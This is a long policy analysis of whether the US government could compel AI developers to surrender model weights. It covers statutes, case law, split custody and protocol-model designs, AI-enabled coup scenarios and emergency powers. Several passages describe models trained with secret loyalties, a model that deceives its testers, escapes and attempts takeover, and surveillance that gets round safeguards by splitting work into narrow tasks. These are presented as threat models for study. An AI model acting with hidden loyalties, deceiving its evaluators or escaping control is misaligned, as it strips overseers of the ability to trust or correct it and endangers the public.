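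Export controls could still help the government get a copy of the weights indirectly. A company shut out of every foreign market might offer a copy in exchange for an export license. A court might find that making the license conditional on the weights had nothing to do with controlling exports, but a developer losing revenue may not want to wait for the ruling.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most US sanctions, applies once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The statute also lets him "direct and compel" transactions in such property, which appears more useful to a government that wants the weights. If a developer has foreign shareholders, officials could claim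 that those shareholders have an interest in everything the company owns.

That argument would probably fail. The same law has a separate confiscation clause, which Congress limited to the property of foreigners who take part in attacks or armed hostilities against the United States. Congress would have had little reason to write such a narrow clause if the president could already take an American company's most valuable asset because a foreign fund owned some of its shares. Ball and Frazier dismiss the law as a basis even for compulsory testing, which would take much less from the developer than handing over a copy of the weights.

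The Act is more useful for deciding who may use a model. Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. The government would still face the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using the Act's emergency powers to restrict "informational materials". Legion Legaltech, a company that challenged the June directive in court, argues that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. The amendment protects the free flow of information to and from other countries, so it would do little to help a developer keep its weights secret from the US government.

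### What the Constitution adds

A president who found no suitable statute might order officials to take the weights anyway. President Truman gave a similar order in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War and he told Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson added, in the concurring opinion that lawyers now cite most, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

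A president who seized weights today would arguably be in a worse position than Truman, because the requisition title of the Defense Production Act has since lapsed. It was in force in 1952, but his administration chose not to use it because the procedure was too slow. The ruling still leaves the government two openings. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president might have independent power in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure. The Selective Service Act of 1948 also lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A model on sale to the public hardly fits that category, though a version built only for the military might come closer.

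The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation" for weights it lawfully seized, but it would not stop the seizure. Courts are usually unwilling to block a taking in advance, because the owner can sue for money afterwards. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the clause, so secret weights probably do too. Deciding what a copy is worth would be much harder. The developer would argue that a secret is valuable because nobody else has it, and would point to customers and investors who left after the seizure. Government lawyers would reply that the company still had its original and that a copy kept on a classified network did not compete with it. A judge might take years to settle the amount.

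The major questions doctrine protects a developer earlier in the process, because judges applying it expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies will need new legislation under the doctrine before they can license frontier models. But ordering one company to hand over one copy of its weights is a much smaller claim of power than imposing a national tariff or a licensing system, and the Defense Production Act plainly authorizes some compulsion. The doctrine would probably weigh most heavily against an administration that claimed a general right to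 every developer's weights.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train a model but not the weights, so it may not help a developer that refuses to hand them over. They rely on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in which a programmer challenged a licensing rule that kept him from publishing his encryption software. The appeals court treated source code as expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. People don't discuss a model's trillions of weights one by one, so Mark and Scher classify weights with object code. They acknowledge that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts and that the question is unsettled. They also favor a policy of government approval for new models, which is easier to defend if the First Amendment doesn't protect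 weights.

A developer could argue that training expresses its judgment about what a model should refuse to do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic choices about content are protected expression, although several justices doubted how far this goes. The argument is strongest against forced retraining, which would make the company build values it rejects into a model. It is weaker against an order for the weights, since officials could remove the refusals themselves without making the company express anything. The government could therefore avoid the most serious free-speech objection to forced retraining by demanding the weights, even though that is the larger demand. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic would still matter if officials demanded the weights to punish a company for criticizing them, but the company would have to prove that motive.

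### Obey first, then sue

A developer would probably not refuse a formal Title I order outright, because willfully disobeying one is a crime for which executives could spend up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein, following the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expects the company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

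That plan works better against an order to provide a service than an order to deliver the weights. Anthropic could run Claude for the department under protest and stop if it won a month later. But if it had already delivered the weights, it could not verify that the department had deleted them, so it would need its restraining order before the delivery date. A deadline as short as Hegseth's in February would leave very little time to find a judge, explain the technology and get a ruling.

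The government may not need to issue an order. Baker observed that having a possible legal power can be enough "to achieve a result through consultation". By the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic refused the terms, but in June it obeyed a letter whose legal basis was doubtful. Legion Legaltech brought its lawsuit without waiting for Anthropic.

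## Can a developer make itself unable to comply?

The idea comes from encrypted messaging. In an end-to-end encrypted service, users' phones create the keys that scramble and unscramble messages, and the company passes along text it cannot read. If an official demands a conversation, the company can hand over only the scrambled version, and it isn't defying the official because it never had the readable one.

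Apple offers similar protection for files stored in iCloud. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, leaves the keys with account holders, so not even Apple can read the data, according to eSecurity Planet's *The UK Renews Clash with Apple Over Encrypted Data Access*. In early 2025 the British government reportedly sent Apple a secret order to open encrypted accounts around the world. The order was a technical capability notice, which Malwarebytes' *Apple battles it out again with the UK over encrypted iCloud access* (2026) describes as an order to build or maintain a specific function, such as a means of removing encryption.

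Apple's inability to unlock files its users had already encrypted protected those files, but it did not stop the government from targeting the system's design. Apple could still change what it offered, and it stopped offering new UK users end-to-end encryption for backups, photos and notes, though it kept iMessage and FaceTime encrypted. People who already used the setting would need to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, since Apple "does not have the ability to automatically disable it on their behalf", as MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Encrypted iCloud Security Feature in UK Amid Government Backdoor Demands* (2025) quotes the company. In August 2026 the Guardian reported another notice, this time covering only British users.

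### Why weights are harder to lock away

An AI developer has to compute with its weights every time a customer asks a question, whereas Apple can store a photo for years without looking at it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies, lists training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying a model's internals as work that needs direct access to the weights. It also says that data must be unencrypted while a chip computes with it.

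Confidential computing reduces this exposure because the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each identified the technique as important for protecting their most capable models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Thiergart and colleagues think current commercial chips still fall short of what they want. But even a perfect chip would run any software that an authorized person had approved, and the developer chooses who is authorized.

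The developer also has to install new versions, keep backups and repair failures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that training a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design, with fixed software, one-way data links and very limited physical access to the building. RAND thinks developers could build such data centers today with proven technology. Perhaps nobody would have routine access to the copy inside, but people would still have to train the model elsewhere and install its successor.

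High-security storage is also meant to stop thieves rather than a government with a court order. The draft standard limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that stealing them would take impractically long. It lets authorized staff move larger amounts on encrypted physical media. That exception is sensible for a company worried about spies, but authorized staff include executives who have decided to obey a court order. Thiergart and colleagues add that private background checks may not be good enough and that developers may need the government's help with vetting. A developer that wanted to keep its weights from its own government would then rely on that government to vet the staff protecting them.

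### Three meanings of "cannot"

A developer that says it "cannot" hand over its weights might mean that nobody is technically able to, that no person or company can do it alone, or that a contract or foreign law forbids it.

Pluralis Research, which wants strangers to train models together over the internet, has come closest to making compliance technically impossible. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a model into consecutive stages and gives each participant only one. A participant might try to collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the system keeps altering the stages. If one stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix V and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U, the system picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The two changes cancel,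 so the model gives the same answers, but a stage saved earlier no longer fits one saved later. In tests on models with about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 changes barely affected performance, and making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3 percent. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched stages by further training needed at least 60 percent of the data required to train from scratch.

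These models are tiny compared with frontier ones. The method also assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines, which would not hold for a government with legal authority over most of the participants. Pluralis has since organized a larger run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional data center. No contributor needed to hold more than one stage of the model. But Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, decided which machines could join, and hosted the service that saved copies of the model, so an official who wanted the weights could ask Pluralis for them.

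Split custody is meant only to make it impossible for the developer to release the weights alone. Suppose a developer encrypts its stored weights and divides the key among itself, a university and a charitable foundation, so that two of them must cooperate to unlock the file. Thiergart and colleagues want a similar arrangement inside a company, where two authorized people would approve sensitive operations and possibly neither would know the whole key. But if both people work for the developer, an order to the developer covers them both, so an arrangement meant to withstand a government must include outsiders.

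Split custody, even with outside custodians, protects a stored copy of the weights better than a running one, unless confidential computing also keeps the developer's own staff from copying the running weights. The model can't serve customers while its weights are locked, so the custodians must agree in advance to let the developer use them on its machines.

A developer could create a legal bar by keeping and running its only copy of the weights in a data center abroad, under a contract that forbids release to any government and in a country that makes such a release a crime. The contract alone would not achieve much, because the Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract to obey an order. Foreign law is a more serious obstacle, but not always enough. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court said that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop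 a US court from ordering a party before it to produce evidence.

Moving model weights abroad may require an export license. The Commerce Department's June letter required Anthropic to get one before any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and before anyone abroad passed the models on, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce has since withdrawn that requirement, but it could send another letter just as suddenly. Foreign custody would then protect only the weights already abroad, and the developer would have to move every new model abroad too.

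### Four orders

How much each arrangement protects the developer depends on what the government orders.

| Order | Nobody can assemble the weights | Several custodians must agree | A contract or foreign law forbids release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights | The developer has nothing complete to give | The developer can give only its part of the key | The developer may be able to comply, at the risk of penalties abroad |
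| Change the design from now on | Protects existing models at most | Protects existing models at most | Protects existing models at most |
| Run the model for us | Little protection | Protects only if custodians must also approve uses | Little protection if the developer still runs the service |
| An order to the other custodians | Depends on how many participants the government can reach | Weak if enough custodians are in the country | Needs a foreign court or government to help |

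All three arrangements work best against a simple demand for the weights. A judge who accepted that the developer held only part of a key could still order it to use that part and to ask the other custodians for theirs. Being unable to comply is normally a defense to contempt of court, but judges are much less forgiving of someone who learns of an order and then makes compliance impossible. Destroying the weights at that point would risk a contempt charge if a court had issued the order, and possibly an obstruction charge. It would also deprive the developer of its own product.

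Britain ordered Apple to change its design. US officials would have more trouble finding the legal power to do the same to an AI developer. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says in Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government has never used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. If officials did find the power, though, a developer would be in a worse position than Apple. Changing how later backups are encrypted doesn't help an investigator who needs a backup from 2024, which may hold the only copy of what he wants. But a government that fails to get this year's model can wait for next year's, which will probably be better.

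Controlling custody of the weights does not prevent compelled operation, because the government does not ask for the weights. Technology that protects weights can even make compelled operation easier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, and the startup Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a borrower runs a model on its own machines without direct access to the weights, while the owner gets reliable records of the amount of computing. This would be a reasonable compromise for an agency that needs a model on its own premises, but the agency could still use the model to read citizens' messages without seeing the weights. To block compelled operation, the custodians would need a say in what the model does each day, which is a much larger job than guarding a key.

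The government can also bypass the developer and send orders to the university and the foundation. If both are in the United States, they face the same courts as the developer and probably have less money for lawyers. A custodian abroad is harder to reach, but the developer then depends on another government, which might cooperate with Washington or take the weights for itself.

### Refusals trained into the model

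A developer might leave the weights where they are and train the model to refuse the uses the developer fears most. Unlike custody arrangements, this offers some protection against compelled operation. If officials order the developer to run the model as it stands and then ask the model for a list of protesters' home addresses, it may refuse, regardless of who is asking. To get the list, the officials would have to make the developer retrain the model, and their legal case for compelling that is weaker than their case for compelling operation.

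Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it creates a different system whose behavior is hard to predict. This supports a developer's claim that officials are demanding a new product more than it supports a claim that the work is impossible. The paper also notes that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Gov to have fewer restrictions than the civilian version, which suggests that a developer can loosen at least some refusals when it wants to.

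All of this depends on the developer holding the weights, since a government with its own copy could retrain the model itself. A developer could make the model's refusals harder to remove by requiring outside custodians to approve any retraining that would weaken them, but that works only while every copy of the weights is subject to this requirement.

Trained refusals are also a crude way to enforce the law. A model cannot check whether an official has a warrant, so if it refuses all surveillance requests it will block some lawful investigations, and if it accepts the official's word it will help with some unlawful ones.

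### What a developer can buy

No developer has shown that it can run a frontier model commercially while leaving itself permanently unable to release the weights. It can more realistically delay their release. If two outside institutions need a week to unlock the weights, a judge has that week to consider a restraining order before delivery. The same delay would be a serious problem if officials needed the weights to deal with a real emergency.

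Outside custodians also make it harder for a government to keep a demand secret. The Record reported that in the Apple case, the British government would neither confirm nor deny that it had issued an order. Officials can more easily keep one company quiet than a company, a university and a foreign data center, each with its own lawyers and directors. A secrecy order might bind all of them, but more people would know about it and have standing to challenge it.

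Finally, if several institutions must agree to release the weights, officials cannot get them just by replacing or winning over one chief executive. This protection is strongest when the custodians have different interests and answer to different people. Three custodians that depend on the same government contracts would not be much more independent than one. Regulators would also have to permit the arrangement.

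## Would refusal protect against misuse by the state?

Keeping the weights from officials is worthwhile only if officials could use them to do harm that would otherwise be harder to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that they could. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the people whose help it would otherwise need. According to the paper, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one. The argument is therefore a reason for others to be wary of developers as well as a reason for developers to refuse their governments.

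### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where officers took power, met widespread discontent and eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government.

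Military coups are very rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson considers executive coups more plausible there. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

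A coup does not need the support of most of the army. In *Seizing Power*, a book Davidson draws on, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody daring to object. Forethought cites the 60 soldiers who removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Plotters who replaced those soldiers with machines would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson thinks they could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems obeyed them and the rest did nothing.

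### How AI could take their place

The simplest way for a leader to escape this dependence is to have AI systems openly loyal to him. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. Their builders train them to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority. Such robots might carry out an illegal order that a human officer would refuse. Davidson suspects that current US law might allow the military to program them to follow the president alone.

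The head of an AI company could also tell its AI researchers to train the next model to be secretly loyal to him. That model would then help build its successor with the same loyalty, and eventually a version of it could be running military equipment that had passed every test.

Finally, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a small group of senior officials have sole use of the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. AI could then help him stay in power, because machines could do the work of anyone who went on strike and could replace even his closest allies.

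All of this requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which Forethought says nobody had in April 2025. Most of the argument is therefore hypothetical, and nobody has shown that AI can replace an army or a civil service. The historical part has better evidence, since past coups have depended on who was willing to cooperate. Researchers have also trained models to hide a goal until a chosen moment, although Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover.

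### Where the weights come in

Possession of the weights would help a president most if he wanted AI officials that were openly loyal to him. A commercial model might refuse some of their work. If he had to ask the developer to retrain it, many of the company's engineers might learn of the request, and they could refuse, resign or warn Congress. An agency with the weights could give the job to a small team with security clearances, and nobody outside the government would need to know. Forethought lists technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, but a leader with a copy of the weights could remove them alone.

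If officials had a copy of the weights and then ordered the developer to shut the model down, they could be the only people still running it. There is no public sign that anyone has planned this, but the Commerce Department's letter in June already led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. Without a shutdown, officials would not have exclusive access, because the developer and its customers would still be using the same model. A developer that wanted to rule out exclusive government access would have to refuse to hand over the weights, since it might have no choice about the shutdown.

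Forethought thinks company leaders are the most likely source of hidden loyalties. But an official with the weights could also add one to a model, and the developer's auditors would never see that version.

A president might manage without the weights, and having them would not solve all his problems. Davidson told Filan that a president can act "in plain sight" by claiming a legitimate reason for each step, so he might buy loyal systems from a willing contractor. Davidson also expects drones and robots to run on hundreds of specialized systems rather than one general model. A frontier model could help engineers design those systems, but they would still have to build and deploy them. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights makes it harder for a leader to get an obedient AI workforce quickly and quietly, though he could still get one slowly and in public.

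### Reading everyone's messages

Mass surveillance needs much less advanced AI than a coup by robots would. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers, and cheap AI labor would let them watch more people or enforce laws selectively against opponents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed tens of thousands of full-time officers and even more informants to watch a country of about 16 million people.

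Suppose an agency already has the messages of a million people, who each send 50 a day, and it wants to know which of them are organizing protests. Someone who spends five seconds on each message can read 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need almost 8,700 readers, plus translators, analysts and supervisors. Some of these people would probably object or tell outsiders about the work. If the agency instead used a machine with 2,560 chips, as many as Los Alamos has in Venado, each chip would have to process one message about every four and a half seconds. The comparison is rough, because a frontier model runs on several chips at once, but a machine of that size would probably be fast enough, and a small staff could run it.

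The table shows what would probably happen with each task, though models differ in what they refuse.

| Task | Who used to do it | Hosted model with safeguards | The agency's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate or summarize a message | Linguists and clerks | Helps, and the developer may keep a log | Helps, and only the agency can keep a log |
| Sort millions of messages by political opinion | Thousands of readers | May help with each message, but the developer could notice the volume | Helps at any volume |
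| Find the names and addresses behind anonymous accounts | Investigators | Probably refuses if the political purpose is obvious | Helps once the agency has trained the refusals away |
| Pick critics to prosecute for minor offenses | Prosecutors and their superiors | Probably refuses if the political purpose is obvious | Helps once the agency has trained the refusals away |

A careful agency could get around many of the refusals by never stating its purpose. Davidson told Filan that setting up a surveillance state involves many "somewhat narrowly defined tasks", which makes it complicated to design guardrails against one. A model that receives a single sentence to translate cannot detect that it is the forty-millionth that day. Forethought therefore recommends that developers log how people use their models and later review the pattern of requests alongside each user's job. In the translation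 example, the logs would show the unusually high volume within a day, provided someone at the developer was allowed to read them.

A developer can be unable to see how a government uses its model even when the government doesn't have the weights. Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used Claude Gov, so it would probably have missed a project like this one. OpenAI runs its own filters and would have a better chance of noticing it. A developer that wants to prevent surveillance should therefore consider who can read the logs as well as who has the weights.

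Some of this surveillance might also be legal. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law, but Amodei complained in February partly because existing law does not account for what AI makes possible. To stop lawful surveillance, a developer would have to apply a stricter standard than the legislature has set, and whether the developer has the right to do so is a separate question.

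### The danger inside the company

Executives who can refuse the state might be able to seize power themselves. A company that trains a frontier model has exclusive access to it by default. Davidson told Filan that a president would have to interfere heavily in the model's development to get the same access. Forethought adds that a chief executive could demand the newest model without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees would be able to notice what he was doing with it.

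Davidson sees other steps that would be harder for a company. It would have to hide any loyalty it planted in a model, and someone with a better test might discover it years later if a copy of the weights still existed. Military engineers would also inspect the systems they bought. He sees reasons on both sides and does not claim to know whether a president or a company is the greater danger. Filan suggested that an executive who made a model secretly loyal should worry that it was really pursuing its own goals. Davidson was not convinced, but he agreed that companies that worry about this may be more careful.

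His point about stored copies is a problem for inability by design. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model would want to lock the weights away so that no outsider could test them, and a system built to keep the weights from the government might serve that purpose well. Evaluator access would remove much of the problem. Forethought wants outside auditors to examine the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code that trained it, and it wants security measures that hold against senior executives. A developer could accept all of this without giving any agency a copy to run independently. If it also refused auditors, its government would have good reason to be suspicious.

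Forethought also proposes sharing advanced capabilities more widely, including with legislators from several parties, auditors, allied governments and journalists, so that no small group has much better AI than everyone else. A developer that hosts its own models could do this without handing over the weights.

Moving the weights into a government project would not solve the problem of misuse by insiders. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, Nathan Reeves runs a single US government project that has taken over frontier AI development. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and tells them to hide a loyalty to him in every later model. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders military robots to surround the White House. He succeeds because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalties.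 Outsiders could just as easily lack the AI needed to detect them in a private company's models.

### Could the government go elsewhere?

Refusal achieves little if the government can get an equally useful model from someone else. The Pentagon's move from Anthropic to other suppliers is the best evidence that it often can. However, those suppliers agreed to provide a service, and there is no public evidence that any of them handed over its weights. Accepting "all lawful uses" also does not commit a company to help with unlawful ones.

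A careful developer's refusal may make the remaining suppliers more dangerous. Forethought wants armed forces to use AI from several independent developers, so that no single company can secretly build a loyalty into AI systems throughout the military. If the developers with the strictest limits drop out, the government will depend on fewer companies, the ones most willing to agree.

An agency could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. It would not need permission, and it could train the refusals away as it could with a seized copy. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit a government that wants full control, since no vendor can withdraw them. He also claims that open models have already reached the frontier, but by most measurements they are still some months behind.

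Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a May 2026 finding by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of overall capability, Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, which it says is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may be longer in particular fields. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model at cyber tasks and was six to seven months behind the closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

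These figures may understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and estimates that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, an agency using open weights would be nearly eight months behind the frontier.

An eight-month lag hardly matters for surveillance, and neither would the age of a seized copy. An agency could use last year's open models to read messages even if every frontier developer refused to help. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a US agency might not trust them on a sensitive network, but it could use open models from American companies instead. Some open models are also good enough for hacking, so an agency that wanted to break into a journalist's browser might not need a frontier developer. In October,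 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

### What a few months are worth

A lag of a few months would matter much more in the coups that Forethought describes, because some of them depend on having far better AI than anyone else. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress within four months as three years do at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be comparable to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that happened, open weights would be a poor substitute for the newest weights when exclusive access was most dangerous, and a developer that kept its newest weights from officials would deny them a large advantage. But this is one researcher's forecast about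 conditions that do not exist yet.

Refusal therefore protects less against misuse that is already possible than against misuse that is still hypothetical. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with open models close behind, has little reason to accept the drawbacks of refusal. The case is much stronger for someone who expects a sudden acceleration, who would also want the arrangements for refusal in place beforehand because there might be no time to make them afterwards.

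A joint refusal would be stronger than a refusal by one company. If every frontier developer kept its newest weights and insisted on reading the logs, officials would have to use open models or train their own. But each company could win business by dropping these conditions, and competitors that agree not to supply a customer may face antitrust claims. A law that applied the same rule to every developer would avoid both problems. Forethought considers laws harder to establish than company policies but harder to remove. To be useful, the law would have to pass before a leader who wanted the weights controlled the legislature.

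Refusal can delay the government even if it eventually finds another supplier. Davidson worried in his conversation with Filan that withholding AI from autocracies would be just "a delaying tactic", because China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to them. Delay is more useful in a country with working courts and elections. Judge Lin blocked one of the designations against Anthropic 23 days after Hegseth signed it, and by then Hegseth had already had to defend it in public. Executive coups usually take years and involve many disputed steps, so a leader who has to fight openly for each one may lose an election first. Forethought expects that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance, in which case even a modest obstacle could stop them. Refusal would do much less against a determined leader who already controlled the courts.

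## When would a government need the weights in an emergency?

An obstacle that slows down a would-be autocrat also slows down an official trying to stop a dangerous model. Governments can ground an airliner or quarantine a ship without the owner's consent, and many people would want them to have similar powers over AI. But a government might need to stop a model, test it or keep it running, and a copy of the weights helps with only some of these tasks.

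### The case for emergency powers

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's newest model makes its AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest the model could soon break out of the company's systems, and the testers do not think they could tell if it was lying to them. When the safety staff ask for a pause, the executives refuse because they expect a less careful competitor to build the same thing. Fewer and fewer researchers understand the experiments, and within days or months the model is far more intelligent than they are. It then tries to take over. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and bring in experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. They expect the government would probably nationalize such research afterwards.

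The company in this story is taking a risk that could make its shareholders rich if it wins the race, but would harm people who never agreed to that risk if the model escapes. Its executives know more about the danger than anyone else, but they also have strong incentives to believe it is small. A judge who needs a week to hear both sides may rule too late. And a developer that has made itself unable to comply with an order for the weights has settled the question in its own favor for every future emergency, including ones nobody has foreseen.

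Other industries can no longer refuse this kind of government access. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes how an American company sold a liquid strep medicine in 1937 that contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time inspectors retrieved the last 234 gallons. Congress then let the Food and Drug Administration seize dangerous products, inspect factories and demand evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Few people today would let a drug company keep inspectors out of its warehouses.

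The comparison is a better argument for letting a government stop a model than for letting it copy one. Nobody could drink the medicine after inspectors took it away, but a model keeps running after officials copy its weights. To remove the danger, they would have to switch off every copy and prevent anyone from making more. Securing the weights within 48 hours could therefore mean posting guards at the developer's data center.

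### Six emergencies

Among the powers in the table below, an incident report is an account of a dangerous event that the developer must give the government. Custody means that somebody other than the developer controls the stored weights but does not run them.

| Emergency | Least intrusive power that would probably work | What fails if the developer cannot comply |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its developer's control | Shutdown order | Officials must find the machines and cut them off themselves |
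| A developer hides or denies a danger | Incident reports and evaluator access, then a shutdown order if needed | Officials depend on whistleblowers and victims, and may stop the wrong model |
| Someone steals the weights | Incident report, then evaluator access to learn what the thief can do | Defenders do not know what to prepare for |
| Insiders misuse the model | Evaluator access that includes usage logs; custody of a copy if the leaders are involved | The insiders keep the only working copy |
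| The developer collapses | Custody, then compelled operation if enough staff remain | The weights disappear, or nobody guards them properly |
| War | Compelled operation; possession if the developer's machines are out of reach | The armed forces must use an older or weaker model |

If a model is out of control, a developer that has deliberately made itself unable to give officials the weights could still turn off the machines that run them, so that inability would do little harm. A model spread across strangers' computers, like those Pluralis Research trains, would be a bigger problem if it no longer depended on Pluralis' own machines, because no single party could turn it off. If a model had already copied itself elsewhere, officials might want to study the original to predict what the copy would do, but they could do that at the developer's offices.

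When a developer denies a danger, officials need to find out whether the developer is right. In June, government testers could have tried the disputed jailbreak on Fable 5 and on the other public models that Anthropic considered equally capable, without access to anyone's weights. It is harder to discover a danger that the developer has kept quiet. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with employees, a hotline for whistleblowers, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also noticed that President Biden's reporting rules, which Trump has since rescinded, required a company to share the results of formal safety tests but not dangers its staff came across in other ways.

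In Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, the developer has paused work on a powerful model until it has better safeguards, but a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without those safeguards. Giving the US government a copy afterwards would not remove the thief's copy. It could help defenders find the weaknesses that the thief's model would find, but so could hosted access to the same model with its filters off. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention. They do the same in a third scenario, in which a company publishes a model's weights and somebody soon finds a cheap way around the safeguards against biological weapons. The government could download that model like anyone else, but having the weights would give it no special power, and the danger would remain.

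Misuse by insiders gives officials a better reason to want a copy of the weights. If a few employees are abusing a model, investigators can read the logs and have the company suspend their accounts, but a chief executive who abuses it may control the logs, the accounts and the off switch. Wasil and colleagues briefly consider a developer whose leaders use their AI to overpower the government. In that case, a government with only hosted access would depend on the conspirators to keep the service running. A copy stored outside the company would give everyone else a model to defend themselves with. But a president who wanted to attempt a coup would be tempted to use the same copy, so it matters who could unlock it.

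The 2024 paper includes no scenario in which a developer collapses, although a company with enormous computing bills could run out of money quickly. The security staff might leave before anyone sold the assets, and creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. Officials would need someone to take custody of the weights immediately. If hospitals or agencies relied on the model, officials would also need people to run it, perhaps at a competitor or a cloud provider that already hosted it. Split custody could help if the outside custodians could still unlock the weights together after the developer closed.

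War is the strongest case for the government having its own copy of the weights. Wasil and colleagues consider a rival that attacks because it fears American AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent, and a struggle over Taiwan's chip factories. They also describe a model that does five to ten years of military research in one year, which they think might justify nationalization. As long as the developer's data centers and networks work, the government can order the company to run the model for it. If missiles or cyberattacks disable them, the armed forces need a copy on their own machines. The department already had something close to that with Claude Gov. The right to run an installed copy might be enough for a short war, but in a longer one, officials would want to adapt the model themselves.

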